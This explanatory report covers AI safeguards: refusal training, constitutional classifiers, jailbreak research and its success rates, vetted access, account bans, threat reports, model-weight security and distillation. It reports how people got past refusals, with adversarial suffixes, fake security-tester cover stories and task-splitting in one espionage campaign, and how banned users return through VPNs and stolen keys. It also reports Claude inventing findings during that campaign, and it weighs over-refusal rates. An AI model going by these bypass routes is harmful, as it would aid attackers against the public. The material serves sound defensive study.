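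Another layer of defense helps most if it fails for different reasons from the others. In Lockdown Mode, two layers shared a weakness, and the same pop-up window escaped both the sandbox's request for consent and the limits on network access. Similarly, a second filter that reads the same email is likely to miss the same deception as the first. A fixed limit applies regardless of the email's content. If each assistant could spend no more than $50 without a fresh login, the victims of the 5,400 successful emails in the table could lose at most $270,000 in purchases. Limiting how many messages an assistant may open for one request would likewise reduce how much of a mailbox a single deception could expose.

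## Stopping users from getting harmful help

Approval prompts and link checks, which protect users from strangers, do not stop users from using the product to harm the public. To prevent that, a company has to decide which requests its product should refuse, and enforce that decision even when people keep rewording their requests.

### From a written policy to a blocked answer

Deciding what counts as harmful help starts with a written policy. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) gives an example from Anthropic that covers chemical weapons. It allows the model to explain high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, but not to help anyone acquire or purify restricted chemicals or scale up their production. The researchers consider it essential to list what is allowed as well as what is forbidden, because otherwise the safeguards block too many harmless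 questions.

The company then trains the model to follow the policy. According to The Star's *Why AI safety controls are not very effective* (2026), the model is typically trained on thousands of requests it should not answer, so that it learns to recognise similar ones. The model doesn't always have to refuse outright. In OpenAI's tests, a reply counts as safe if nothing in it breaks the policy, so a partial answer can pass.

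Refusal training makes a model more likely to refuse harmful requests but, like training against hidden instructions, doesn't guarantee the result, so companies add other safeguards. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released on September 3, 2026, has several. It is the first model OpenAI has rated "Critical" for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

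OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the model's layers of safeguards. A fast classifier checks whether a conversation concerns cybersecurity, biology or chemistry. If it does, a slower model compares the answer with a list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high. For higher-risk uses, another classifier reads Astra's activations, the internal signals it computes as it writes. If these suggest that harmful text is coming, the application pauses the answer while a separate check decides whether to block it.

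OpenAI also varies the limits by account. Astra refuses most cybersecurity requests that could serve good or bad purposes if they come from accounts OpenAI considers higher risk, and the monitoring of those accounts takes in more context. In serious cases, OpenAI bans the account. For biology, OpenAI trains the model's refusals separately from the classifiers so that a trick that defeats one is less likely to defeat the other.

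### The strings of 2023

In ChatGPT's first months, people got past its refusals by writing inventive prompts by hand. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) automated this process in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*. Their program searched for a string of characters, often gibberish to a human, that made a model comply with a forbidden request when added to the prompt. The search required access to a model's internal calculations, so the team ran it on open models, which anyone can download. The strings it found also worked on closed models whose internals the team had never seen.

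The team tested 388 harmful requests and counted an attack as successful if any of several strings worked.

| Model | Success rate of the request alone | Success rate with the strings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 1.8% | 86.6% |
| GPT-4 | 8.0% | 46.9% |
| Claude 1 | 0% | 47.9% |
| Claude 2 | 0% | 2.1% |
| PaLM 2 (Google) | 0% | 66.0% |

Zou and colleagues showed individual examples of harmful answers from the public versions of ChatGPT, Bard and Claude but did not measure how often they occurred. GPT-3.5 may have been the most vulnerable because one of the open models, Vicuna, had been trained on ChatGPT's answers.

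The researchers warned the companies before publishing. Metz (2023) reported that Anthropic was looking for ways to block such attacks and admitted that "there is more work to be done". OpenAI said it was consistently working to make its models more robust. Google said it had built important guardrails into Bard and would keep improving them. The companies could block the published strings, but Zico Kolter, one of the researchers, pointed out that anyone could quickly generate as many new ones as they wanted.

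Since then, companies have relied less on the model's own refusals. A classifier that reads the answer has a good chance of catching such an attack whatever string the attacker uses, because the answer still has to contain the harmful information. Sharma and colleagues list this attack among those their output classifier counters. OpenAI also trains its models against GPT-Red's attacks.

Even so, the underlying weakness remains. The Star reported in May 2026 that researchers in Italy had used a single way of rewording requests to get 31 AI systems to ignore their safety controls. Matt Fredrikson, who worked on the 2023 attack and now runs a company that secures AI systems, said determined people can still bypass such controls, "sometimes without significant effort".

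### Classifiers that learn from written rules

Anthropic's classifiers are meant to stop universal jailbreaks, which work across many different forbidden requests. Sharma and colleagues worry less about a single leaked answer, because making a chemical or biological weapon takes many steps and a novice would need detailed and reliable help with most of them.

To build the classifiers, the team uses a model without refusal training to write questions and answers for every category in the policy, both permitted and forbidden. The team expands this set by translating and paraphrasing the examples and adding known jailbreaks. It then trains one classifier to check the user's input and another to check the model's output. The output classifier reassesses the answer after every token, so it can stop the answer partway through. When a new threat appears, the team can edit the rules and generate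 new examples.

Anthropic tested an early version through HackerOne, a company that runs reward programmes for hackers. It invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak that would answer ten forbidden questions. Anthropic estimated that participants spent more than 3,000 hours on it. Nobody got answers to all ten questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model would give. One apparent success came from a fault in the surrounding software, which sent up to 128 more tokens of text after the classifier had flagged the answer.

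That early version refused far too many harmless requests, so the team built a more practical one. In automated tests, the model with the new classifiers refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, compared with 14% without them. The classifiers caused it to refuse an additional 0.38% of real users' requests and increased the computing needed to run it by 23.7%. The 3,000 hours of testing were done on the early version, so neither version had been shown to both withstand prolonged attack and refuse few harmless requests.

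*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports that later testers did find universal jailbreaks, four of them, against a system of the same general design. Each got the model to answer all the test questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model, and they took an average of 27 hours to find. One weakness was that the output classifier did not see the question, and an answer in coded language can look harmless on its own.

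The 2026 system judges the question and answer together. To save money, it starts with a probe, a very simple classifier that uses activations the guarded model has already computed. At each token the probe calculates

p = σ(w · a + b)

where a is the list of activations, w and b are numbers learned in training, and σ turns the result into a probability that the exchange is harmful. The system smooths these scores over neighbouring tokens so that one odd word doesn't set off an alarm. The probe passed about 5.5% of real traffic to a larger classifier, and the system then combined the two scores with nearly equal weight. In tests, a probe and a classifier together did better than two ordinary classifiers, apparently because their mistakes overlapped less.

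| | Practical version, 2025 | Successor, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Testing | Automated (people had spent over 3,000 hours on the earlier version) | About 1,736 hours by people, in 198,000 attempts |
| Result | Refused over 95% of jailbreak attempts, up from 14% without classifiers | One serious jailbreak, which did not answer all eight questions |
| Refusals of real traffic | 0.38 percentage points more than without classifiers | 0.05% |
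| Computing cost | 23.7% of the cost of running the model | 3.5% of the cost of the previous classifiers |

The two computing figures are on different scales. If the previous classifiers used about as much computation as the 2025 version, the new system adds less than 1% to the computation needed to run the model. This is a large and well-supported reduction from the previous classifiers.

The evidence that the new system is harder to break is weaker. Cunningham and colleagues count a jailbreak as serious if it answers more than five of the eight questions in reasonable detail. Testers found 13 of these in 695,000 attempts on the previous system. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, but one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The reward programme can also miss jailbreaks. Its participants found no universal jailbreak against an intermediate version, but experts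 outside the programme found one with substantial effort and automated tools.

A jailbreak that gets through may also make the model's answers less useful to the attacker. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4, its score on a set of difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 49% with one and to 32.3% with the other. The gap worries the researchers because it suggests that attackers could find a jailbreak that lowers the model's performance even less.

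### Ten minutes or seven hours

The UK government's AI Security Institute tested the safeguards of several companies' AI systems and found universal jailbreaks in every system, according to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025. But the effort required had risen sharply. The institute compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed 10 minutes to break the older one with a publicly known method. The newer one took more than seven hours and required a new method.

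The fortyfold increase to seven hours is a real improvement, but it measures how long the first person takes to find a jailbreak. Once someone publishes the method, others can copy it in minutes, as the testers did with the older system. The extra time therefore protects the public only if the company fixes the weakness before the method spreads. That is harder when attackers keep a method to themselves, which The Star says some do.

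Progress has also been uneven. The AI Security Institute often found it much easier to jailbreak models for requests outside biology, and basic public methods still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not noticeably safer. In data from a public attack contest, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute thinks robustness depends mostly on how much work a company puts into its defences.

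### What Astra's 91.5% measures

Two days before Astra's release, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests (uncertainty range 88.4% to 94.4%), compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol (53.9% to 64.1%). The ranges do not overlap, so chance does not explain the difference.

The remaining 8.5% comes from test prompts that attacking models such as GPT-Red wrote specifically to get past refusals. Many real requests for harmful help are much cruder, so the figure does not show how often criminals get what they want from Astra. OpenAI also tested Astra without the product's classifiers, which a jailbreak would still have to get past even if it worked on the model.

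Real attackers could succeed more than 8.5% of the time. The attacking models wrote their prompts to beat earlier OpenAI models, which makes Sol look weak and may make Astra look stronger than it would against prompts written for it. As a partial safeguard, half the prompts came from an attacking model that OpenAI had not used in Astra's training. Real attackers can also try again. If every attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who made ten attempts would succeed at least once 59% of the time. Real attempts are not independent, but the rate per prompt is still a poor guide to whether someone who keeps trying for a week will succeed.

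OpenAI's tests of the model together with its safeguards are more relevant to that person. Previously reported cybersecurity jailbreaks did not produce a working attack on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into attacks. OpenAI found new jailbreaks that got some help with writing attacks, and the company says it has added protections against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for severity.

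Cybersecurity was Astra's weakest category, below biology and violence, where it scored between 94.7% and 98.3%. One likely reason is that legitimate security work often looks like criminal activity.

### The same request from a defender or a criminal

A user might give an assistant the code for a hospital's booking system and ask it to find a flaw and prove that the flaw can be exploited. A security engineer needs that proof to decide what to repair first, but a criminal could use it to break in. Both can type the same request and claim to work for the hospital, so no amount of training lets a model tell them apart from the text alone.

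Checking each request separately makes harmful use harder to stop. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps, across several sessions or accounts, into a harmful operation. Other subjects are easier to police, and the AI Security Institute observes that a company can more safely block a category of misuse that has few legitimate uses.

Blocking every request that could help an intruder would also deny help to people who protect networks. The Star reports that companies sometimes leave a known loophole open for this reason.

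OpenAI considers who is asking when it decides what help to allow. Its vetted-access programme, called Trusted Access for Cyber or Daybreak, offers approved defenders a less restrictive setting, Daybreak Blue. Organisations apply on behalf of their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. Members must turn on extra account security, and OpenAI still monitors their activity and blocks the most dangerous requests. It gave a small group of testers access first and planned to expand. A similar programme for biology admits vetted research organisations.

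Of the tasks that required a working demonstration of a flaw, Astra completed 2.4% with standard access and 92% with Daybreak Blue. For simulated attacks, which companies use to test their own defences, the figure rose from 7.4% to 76.9%. Even with Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of a broader set of advanced requests, many of which fall outside the programme's purpose.

These results also show that a security engineer without vetted access gets almost no help from Astra when she needs to demonstrate a flaw. Vetting may be easy for a bank's security department but difficult for a volunteer who maintains free software. Vetting also makes approved accounts more valuable to steal, and OpenAI lists the takeover of trusted accounts among the threats it plans for.

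### The cost of turning away honest users

Before the release, OpenAI warned that its extra checks could slow, pause or stop legitimate work, including work that seems unrelated to cybersecurity. The trade-off is clearest in biology. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, found that Astra with its safeguards refused 82.9% of requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for Sol, but also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, up from 1%. In OpenAI's own biology tests, the model's wrongful refusals rose from 1.1% to 2.2%.

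Across OpenAI's general safety tests, Astra refused harmless requests less often than earlier models did. Its extra caution is therefore concentrated in the subjects OpenAI considers most dangerous. OpenAI suspects that GPT-6 Luna, a cheaper model in the same family, got some of its high jailbreak scores by refusing more requests of every kind.

Even a filter that rarely makes mistakes can block more honest requests than malicious ones, because nearly all requests are honest. Suppose one request in 10,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 95% of those while wrongly blocking 0.05% of the others. Out of a million requests, it would block 95 malicious ones and about 500 honest ones. That trade-off may be reasonable when a missed request could contribute to a biological weapon and an honest user loses a few minutes, but it would be a poor one for letters about overdue invoices, which thousands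 of ordinary businesses write every day.

### Models that anyone can download

Critics object that refusals by OpenAI or Anthropic are pointless and mostly inconvenience honest people, because a user whose request ChatGPT refuses can download an open model and run it on their own computer. Noam Schwartz, who runs the AI security company Alice, said in The Star that removing such a model's refusals had been very complicated a year earlier, but "now you can just do it from your phone". The user can also run the model without classifiers, and its maker cannot fix a copy it does not control.

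The AI Security Institute agrees that safeguards will not prevent all misuse, but argues that they give defenders time to prepare. At the end of 2025, it estimated that open models were four to eight months behind the best closed ones. If companies guard their most capable models well, most criminals have to wait until a new ability reaches an open model. The institute calls this delay an "adaptation buffer". Daybreak applies the same idea by letting approved defenders use Astra to find and repair flaws before criminals have anything comparable. Open models may also become safer if their makers leave dangerous material out of the training data, though the evidence for this is still early.

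The reply is convincing for abilities that open models lack, such as Astra's most advanced hacking skills. It is much weaker for ordinary fraud. Open models can already write a persuasive letter, so a refusal does little more than inconvenience a fraudster.

Even for advanced hacking, the benefit of delay depends on how much defenders repair before open models catch up. A delay of several months greatly helps a software company that fixes a flaw within a week, but does little for a hospital with old equipment that nobody updates. Strict vetting also shortens the time defenders have to find their own flaws with the model, because they must first wait for approval.

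## Finding and removing accounts that abuse the product

A classifier that blocks individual requests can miss an abuser who splits harmful work into steps that each look ordinary. Companies therefore also watch what an account does over days or weeks. In the October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, OpenAI describes its focus as "patterns of threat actor behavior rather than isolated model interactions".

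### From a flag to a ban

Software first flags suspicious accounts, such as those that send an unusual volume of requests or repeatedly ask about breaking into networks. An investigator then reads enough of the account's activity to decide whether the user is a criminal or, for example, a security firm testing a client's defences.

If the account is abusive, the investigator looks for others run by the same people. Related accounts may share a payment card, a device or a network address, or their users may ask for changes to the same document. Abusers sometimes make this easier. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes people running a covert social media campaign who asked ChatGPT to polish their work reports, which revealed the precautions they were taking.

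The company also has to decide when to act. If it immediately bans the first account it finds, the operators may abandon the others before investigators find them, but the abuse continues while it waits.

A ban stops the abuse on only one service. OpenAI reports in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that abusers typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and rarely stick to one platform. Companies therefore warn one another, the victims and the authorities. For instance, an earlier report by Anthropic helped OpenAI connect one operation to a group it had already disrupted.

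### A hacking campaign run through Claude Code

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected a group using Claude Code to break into other organisations' networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributes the campaign to a group sponsored by the Chinese state. The operators chose about 30 targets, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Claude searched the networks for weak points, wrote attack code, tried stolen passwords and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value.

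The operators got past Claude's refusal training by claiming to work for security firms that were running defensive tests. Their software also split each attack into small technical tasks for separate copies of Claude, so that no single task revealed the attack's purpose.

Anthropic estimates from the pace, volume and pattern of the requests that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. At times there were several requests per second. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

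Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity. Over the next ten days it investigated, banned accounts as it identified them, and notified the authorities and affected organisations. It confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions. The victims still needed the warning because banning accounts could not undo these intrusions, and there were signs that the group had already given other teams access to the victims' systems.

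Claude also reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check its results.

The 80 to 90% figure measures how the group divided the work between people and Claude, not how much more the group achieved than it would have without AI. The attackers relied mostly on freely available hacking tools, which a skilled team could have run by hand, and Anthropic offers no comparison with such a team. Still, Claude probably saved them a great deal of labour, given the speed of the attacks and the number of simultaneous targets.

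### Two propaganda campaigns

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* that it had banned two groups of accounts, one from Russia and one from Iran. The Russian operators appeared to control the Social Research Center, which claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America. According to Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, the center's local employees apparently did not know who was behind it. The Russian campaign mainly aimed to damage Ukraine's reputation in the region.

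According to NPR's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026), the operators mainly used ChatGPT to write reports for their superiors. They used it less often for fake leaked documents and scripts for false recordings. The center's employees produced most of its published research themselves.

Some of the fakes had visible effects. During protests in Bolivia in May, the group released a recording of a supposed water company employee who claimed that the government was about to cut off La Paz's water. The government denied this, according to *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks* (Johnson, 2026). The operators also said they had posed as an education authority in Peru and tricked schools into holding activities about Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles during the Second World War. A Peruvian news outlet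 reported one such event, and a Polish article about it prompted a member of the European Parliament to suggest an entry ban on Bandera's supporters. In other cases, OpenAI found that the operators had taken credit for events they did not cause.

The Iranian operators used ChatGPT more directly. They invented seven journalists and used the model to improve long articles about the war between the US and Iran and to write pitches to editors. About a dozen outlets, including one with nearly 2 million Facebook followers, published or republished almost 100 of the articles between July 2025 and October 2026. The operators' social media comments attracted little attention.

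OpenAI rates the impact of such campaigns from 1 to 6, and few rise above 2. It gave the Russian campaign a 5 and the Iranian one a 4. The ratings cover each campaign as a whole, so they don't measure the harm done by AI. The Russian campaign was rated higher although AI seems to have contributed less to it. Darren Linvill, who studies online influence at Clemson University, told NPR that the model had helped the Iranians write text authentic enough for legitimate outlets to publish, which would have been much harder for them a few years ago.

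Press coverage does not explain what first alerted OpenAI. Linvill thinks the Russians' habit of writing their reports with ChatGPT "helped get them caught". OpenAI shared information about both campaigns with the authorities, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

### An exploit found before a mass attack

Google's threat researchers found an attacker with a zero-day exploit, a way to use a software flaw before its maker has a fix ready. Google says this is the first such exploit it believes was developed with AI. The attacker planned to use it widely, and Google says its discovery "may have prevented that from happening". The evidence does not include any measured harm.

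Google can look for such attacks both in its own product and on victims' systems. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws on activity in Gemini, the group's own research and the work of Mandiant, a Google business that helps organisations after break-ins. Investigators who examine a victim's systems may find signs of AI even if the attacker used another company's model. But they don't see the conversation that produced the code, so their conclusion about whether the attacker used AI is less certain than one based on an account's records.

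Google also disables accounts that misuse Gemini. iTnews' *State-sponsored threat actors abuse Gemini AI, Google says* reports misuse during 2025 by groups linked to China, Iran, Russia and North Korea. It also warns of attackers who pose as students in hacking competitions. This cover story, like that of the supposed security testers who used Claude, would be true of many honest users.

### What threat reports leave out

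Companies can report only the abuse they detect, and they choose which cases to publish. Anthropic acknowledges that it sees only how people use Claude. The law firm Mishcon de Reya adds that skilled attackers may choose open models or other providers to avoid monitoring, so Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do (Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model*).

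This selection makes trends hard to interpret. In Anthropic's data, the use of AI to improve phishing messages fell by 8.6%. Mishcon de Reya takes this as a sign that criminals have moved on to more serious uses, but the criminals may instead have moved their phishing to models that nobody monitors. A rise in published cases could also reflect either more abuse or more investigators.

These reports also serve the companies' commercial interests by showing customers that someone is watching for misuse and by advertising how capable the models are. Anthropic argues in its report that the abilities the hackers exploited also make Claude crucial for defence. However, it also made the unflattering disclosures that the hackers had deceived Claude with a simple cover story and that Claude had invented results.

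The most important missing evidence is a comparison with what the same people could have done without the model. Companies seldom provide one, and for a secret operation the comparison may be impossible. The best available substitute is detail like that in OpenAI's account of the Russian campaign, which separates office work from the production of fakes. OpenAI concluded that both campaigns "closely resembled complex influence operations of the pre-AI age", with AI making some of the work easier.

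### Why most flagged users are innocent

Suppose that a product has a billion users and that 10,000 of them are abusive. A detector catches 99% of the abusers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. All these figures are illustrative. The detector flags 9,900 abusers, but it also flags 999,990 innocent people. The share of flags that are correct is

9,900 / (9,900 + 999,990) ≈ 1%.

As with filters on single requests, the detector flags more innocent users than abusers because nearly all users are honest. It flags about one innocent user in 1,000, and would have to flag only about one in 100,000 for half of its flags to be correct.

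If the company banned everyone the detector flagged, it would remove about 100 innocent customers for each abuser. Having people review the flagged accounts first would prevent this, but at ten minutes per account it would take about 168,000 hours, or a year's work for roughly 100 people. The company would have to repeat the review whenever it ran the detector again.

Investigators can improve these odds by adding a second check or by starting from accounts they already know to be abusive. In the table, the second check catches 90% of the remaining abusers and wrongly flags 1% of the innocent users. The last row shows the results of using the original detector on 2,000 accounts that share a payment card or device with a banned one, assuming half of them are abusive.

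| Method | Abusers flagged | Innocent users flagged | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector applied to all users | 9,900 | 999,990 | 1% |
| Detector, then a second check | 8,910 | 10,000 | 47% |
| Detector applied to 2,000 linked accounts | 990 | 1 | 99.9% |

The second check works this well only if its mistakes are unrelated to the detector's. Two programs that both read conversations could wrongly flag a novelist who writes about poisoners, but her payment and login records would look normal. Linking accounts gives much better results with the same detector because abusers are much more common among the accounts it examines. The links can also be misleading, since a family may share a card and a university may share a network address.

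Checking payments and logins before reading conversations also protects privacy. If investigators opened every conversation that the detector flagged, they would read the private messages of about 100 innocent people for each abuser, which might concern an illness, a debt or a violent partner. Investigators can start with the flagged passage and read more only if they are still suspicious, though they sometimes need the wider conversation to tell a security tester from an attacker.

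Even careful reviewers make mistakes. If they wrongly banned 5% of the 10,000 innocent users left after the second check, 500 people would lose their accounts, along with their stored conversations and any tasks the assistant was running for them. They need a way to appeal to someone who didn't make the original decision. The company also has to decide how much to tell them. A user can't contest a ban without knowing the reason, but a real abuser would learn from a detailed explanation what to change.

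A company needs stronger evidence to report a user to the police than to ban them, because it can restore an account within a day but can't undo the suspicion once officers have begun to act on it.

### Where banned users go

Some banned users come back. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes "recidivist" activity by STORM-2035, an influence operation that OpenAI had disrupted before. Opening a new account is easy if it requires only a new email address. OpenAI doesn't allow access from Russia, but the operators of the Social Research Center got around this with virtual private networks (VPNs), which hide a user's location.

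Others buy access from resellers. A program normally uses a model through an API, an interface for software, with a secret key that works like a password. Criminals steal these keys and resell them on a black market, according to Security Affairs' *Google*. One product, Xanthorox, was advertised as a private AI built for crime, but it ran on commercial and open-source tools.

Resale of stolen keys makes abuse harder to trace to a person, because the AI company sees many buyers' requests under one key, possibly mixed with the rightful owner's. Banning the account punishes the victim of the theft, and the buyers can move to another stolen key. Cancelling the key and helping the owner secure the account is fairer, but it doesn't identify the buyers either.

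An abuser can also switch to an open model and run it where no AI company can see the requests. On November 24, 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster*, which reports a marked rise in AI-assisted cyberattacks since September. The attackers use software originally designed to test an organisation's own defences. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that the NCSC attributes their lower costs largely to combining this software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers".

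Bans by the large AI companies do little against attackers who have made this switch. But the NCSC found that the attacks exploited no new kinds of weakness and that victims could prevent nearly all of them with good security practice. The attacks are also easy to detect for now because the software makes so many attempts, although future versions may be stealthier.

Bans are still useful against people who want the strongest models, because open models are less capable. Bans also slow an operation down and may expose its other accounts.

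### Identity checks and private use

A company could make bans harder to evade by requiring every user to prove who they are. A banned person would then need another identity, not just another email address, to return. Investigators could link accounts more reliably, and the police would have a name to follow up. OpenAI already verifies the individuals and organisations that want fewer restrictions on cybersecurity work.

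Extending identity checks to everyone would change how people use an assistant. Someone with an embarrassing illness may ask about it only because the question isn't linked to their identity. A journalist or dissident may have more to fear from a record of their questions than from criminals. People without identity documents would lose access. The company would also have to store the documents or trust a supplier with them. The Mixpanel breach exposed names and email addresses, and a similar breach at an identity-checking firm could expose passports.

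If the illustrative product with a billion users required identification, 100,000 people would have to identify themselves for every abuser, and the most determined abusers might still get through. The Russian operators had employees in Latin America who didn't know whom they worked for, and one of those employees could have opened an account with genuine documents. Stolen keys and accounts are already tied to their owners' identities, and an open model doesn't require an account.

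Identity checks, like refusals, are most justified where open models cannot offer the same dangerous help. For ordinary conversation, the checks would mostly burden honest people.

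## Protecting the model from theft, copying and tampering

Refusals, classifiers and bans work only while the company runs the model on its own servers. A thief who runs a stolen copy of the weights elsewhere faces no classifiers or bans, and can remove the refusal training, as people already do with open models.

A thief also avoids most of the cost of building a model. The American research organisation RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million for training GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It puts the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens. The thief would also need the model's architecture (the arrangement of calculations that use the weights), but might be able to work it out from the weights.

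### Five levels of security for model weights

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal a model's weights, from guessing a password to placing a spy among the job candidates. It then defined five security levels based on the strongest attackers each should stop. Each level includes the measures of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Some of the measures it adds |
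|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multi-factor authentication, access logs, basic encryption |
| SL2 | Professional hackers who make a moderate effort | Weights kept only on servers, encryption keys kept in a dedicated system |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | Tight limits on access, checks on insiders, two independent layers of security |
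| SL4 | Most operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption while the model runs, four layers |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight layers |

An insider is someone with legitimate access, such as an employee, who may act out of anger, for money or under threat. SL2 does not cover insiders, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks for a company at that level. Researchers need to run experiments on a model, but few of them need to copy the file. At SL3, they use the weights through software that makes copying difficult, and the most sensitive actions require more than one person's approval. These limits also hinder an outsider who has stolen an employee's login. Some of the experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the company limits access to the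 low tens of people, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical.

Encryption makes a stolen file useless to a thief who doesn't have the key. But a model normally has to be decrypted before it can answer questions, so someone who controls the computer then can read the weights. Confidential computing, which RAND includes in SL4, uses special hardware to protect data even while it is being used. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that it would be a major improvement, though RAND judged in mid-2024 that the technology was not yet ready for large-scale use.

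Limits on outgoing data work because a model's weights are far larger than its answers. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, a thief could copy a one-terabyte model in about 13 minutes. If the hardware limited outgoing data to 100 kilobytes per second, the copy would take 116 days, which gives the company time to notice, and the machine could still send out about 17,000 words a second. The limit has to apply to small groups of machines, because a service that answers a million people at once, at 200 bytes per second each, sends out as much data as the whole model in under 90 minutes. RAND's experts argued heatedly about this measure. Some considered it extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, while others thought it ineffective and damaging.

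RAND wrote in 2024 that no company could yet achieve SL5. SL5 is especially difficult for a public assistant, because the copies of the weights used to serve customers cannot sit on an isolated network. The first version of a detailed standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, appeared in 2026. Experts disagree about whether the top levels make sense. Some told RAND that SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others said that no system could seriously hinder the most capable states.

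A company's methods could still be stolen even if its model weights were perfectly protected. RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) points out that this know-how is spread across code, documents and people's heads, and that a brief conversation or a glance at a screen can reveal some of it.

### What companies claim and what outsiders can check

In July 2023, seven AI companies promised the White House that they would protect model weights, among other things (Ee and O'Brien, *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*). When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, it said it had strengthened the security of its internal work on the model. Its *Safety overview* (2026) lists stricter isolation, monitoring of everything the model does internally, and encryption of checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training.

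These measures are sensible, but the overview does not explain who holds the keys, how many people can use them, or whether the weights stay encrypted while the model runs. So an outsider can't tell which of RAND's levels the measures would meet. In a talk called *Security*, Lisa Thiergart said there is no public statement of where the companies stand. She also said that researchers sometimes still kept weights on their own laptops, though she expected this to become rarer. A company that allowed this would not meet SL2.

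Some of the secrecy is justified because a full description of the defences would help a thief. But secrecy leaves the public to rely on indirect evidence, such as Hacktron's break-in to OpenAI's internal code repository. The break-in shows that one of the outer defences failed, but not that the weights were within reach.

There are also few publicly known cases of stolen weights. In 2024 RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a model among the best of its time had leaked permanently. The models were Meta's, in 2023, and the French company Mistral's, in 2024. Both companies had already given the model to some outsiders, so neither leak required a break-in. The shortage of cases is only weak evidence that weights are safe, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public.

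### Copying through the front door

A rival can copy some of a model's abilities without access to its weights. In distillation, developers send a strong model many questions, keep the best answers, and train a weaker model to produce similar ones. AI companies routinely do this with their own models to make cheaper versions. The set of answers need not be large. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals as chip curbs bite* (2026), a Reuters investigation based on more than 300 Chinese documents, describes researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University who selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. The researchers translated the answers to make 10,750 training examples in two languages, then used these to further train an Alibaba model.

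In February 2026 Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling Claude on a much larger scale. Its report *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) describes over 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and attributes more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, more than 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and more than 150,000 to DeepSeek. The requests concentrated on Claude's strengths, such as programming and using tools. Some asked Claude to write out the reasoning behind a finished answer, so that another model could learn that reasoning too.

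The total averages about 670 exchanges per account, or 22 a day if spread over a month, which a programmer might easily exceed. RAND's SL3 includes a limit on how often one login can query the model, but a limit generous enough for that programmer would not stop an account with average use. A stricter limit would mainly make the copiers open more accounts. Some use was heavier than average, though. Anthropic says Moonshot used "hundreds" of accounts, which means more than 3,400 exchanges each, so a limit might have caught some of those.

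Opening more accounts is easy because resellers do it in bulk. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies bought access through proxy services that replaced each banned account with a new one. One service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying requests with those of other customers.

Anthropic found the campaigns by comparing accounts. A request for Claude to act as an expert data analyst looks innocent on its own, but it looks suspicious when hundreds of accounts send tens of thousands of variations of it. DeepSeek's accounts also shared payment methods and sent requests at coordinated times. Anthropic caught MiniMax's campaign while it was still running. When Anthropic released a new Claude model during the campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half of its traffic to it within 24 hours.

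Anthropic says it traced some accounts to individual researchers and that other companies saw the same behaviour. Outsiders can't inspect the records behind these claims, and Anthropic has a commercial interest in stopping its rivals. Its warning that the copies will probably lack Claude's safeguards is plausible, but the company presents no tests of the copies. Its concern about military use is better supported. AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026) describes a Reuters review of more than 80 papers and patents, which found that military researchers had trained systems on the outputs of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models.

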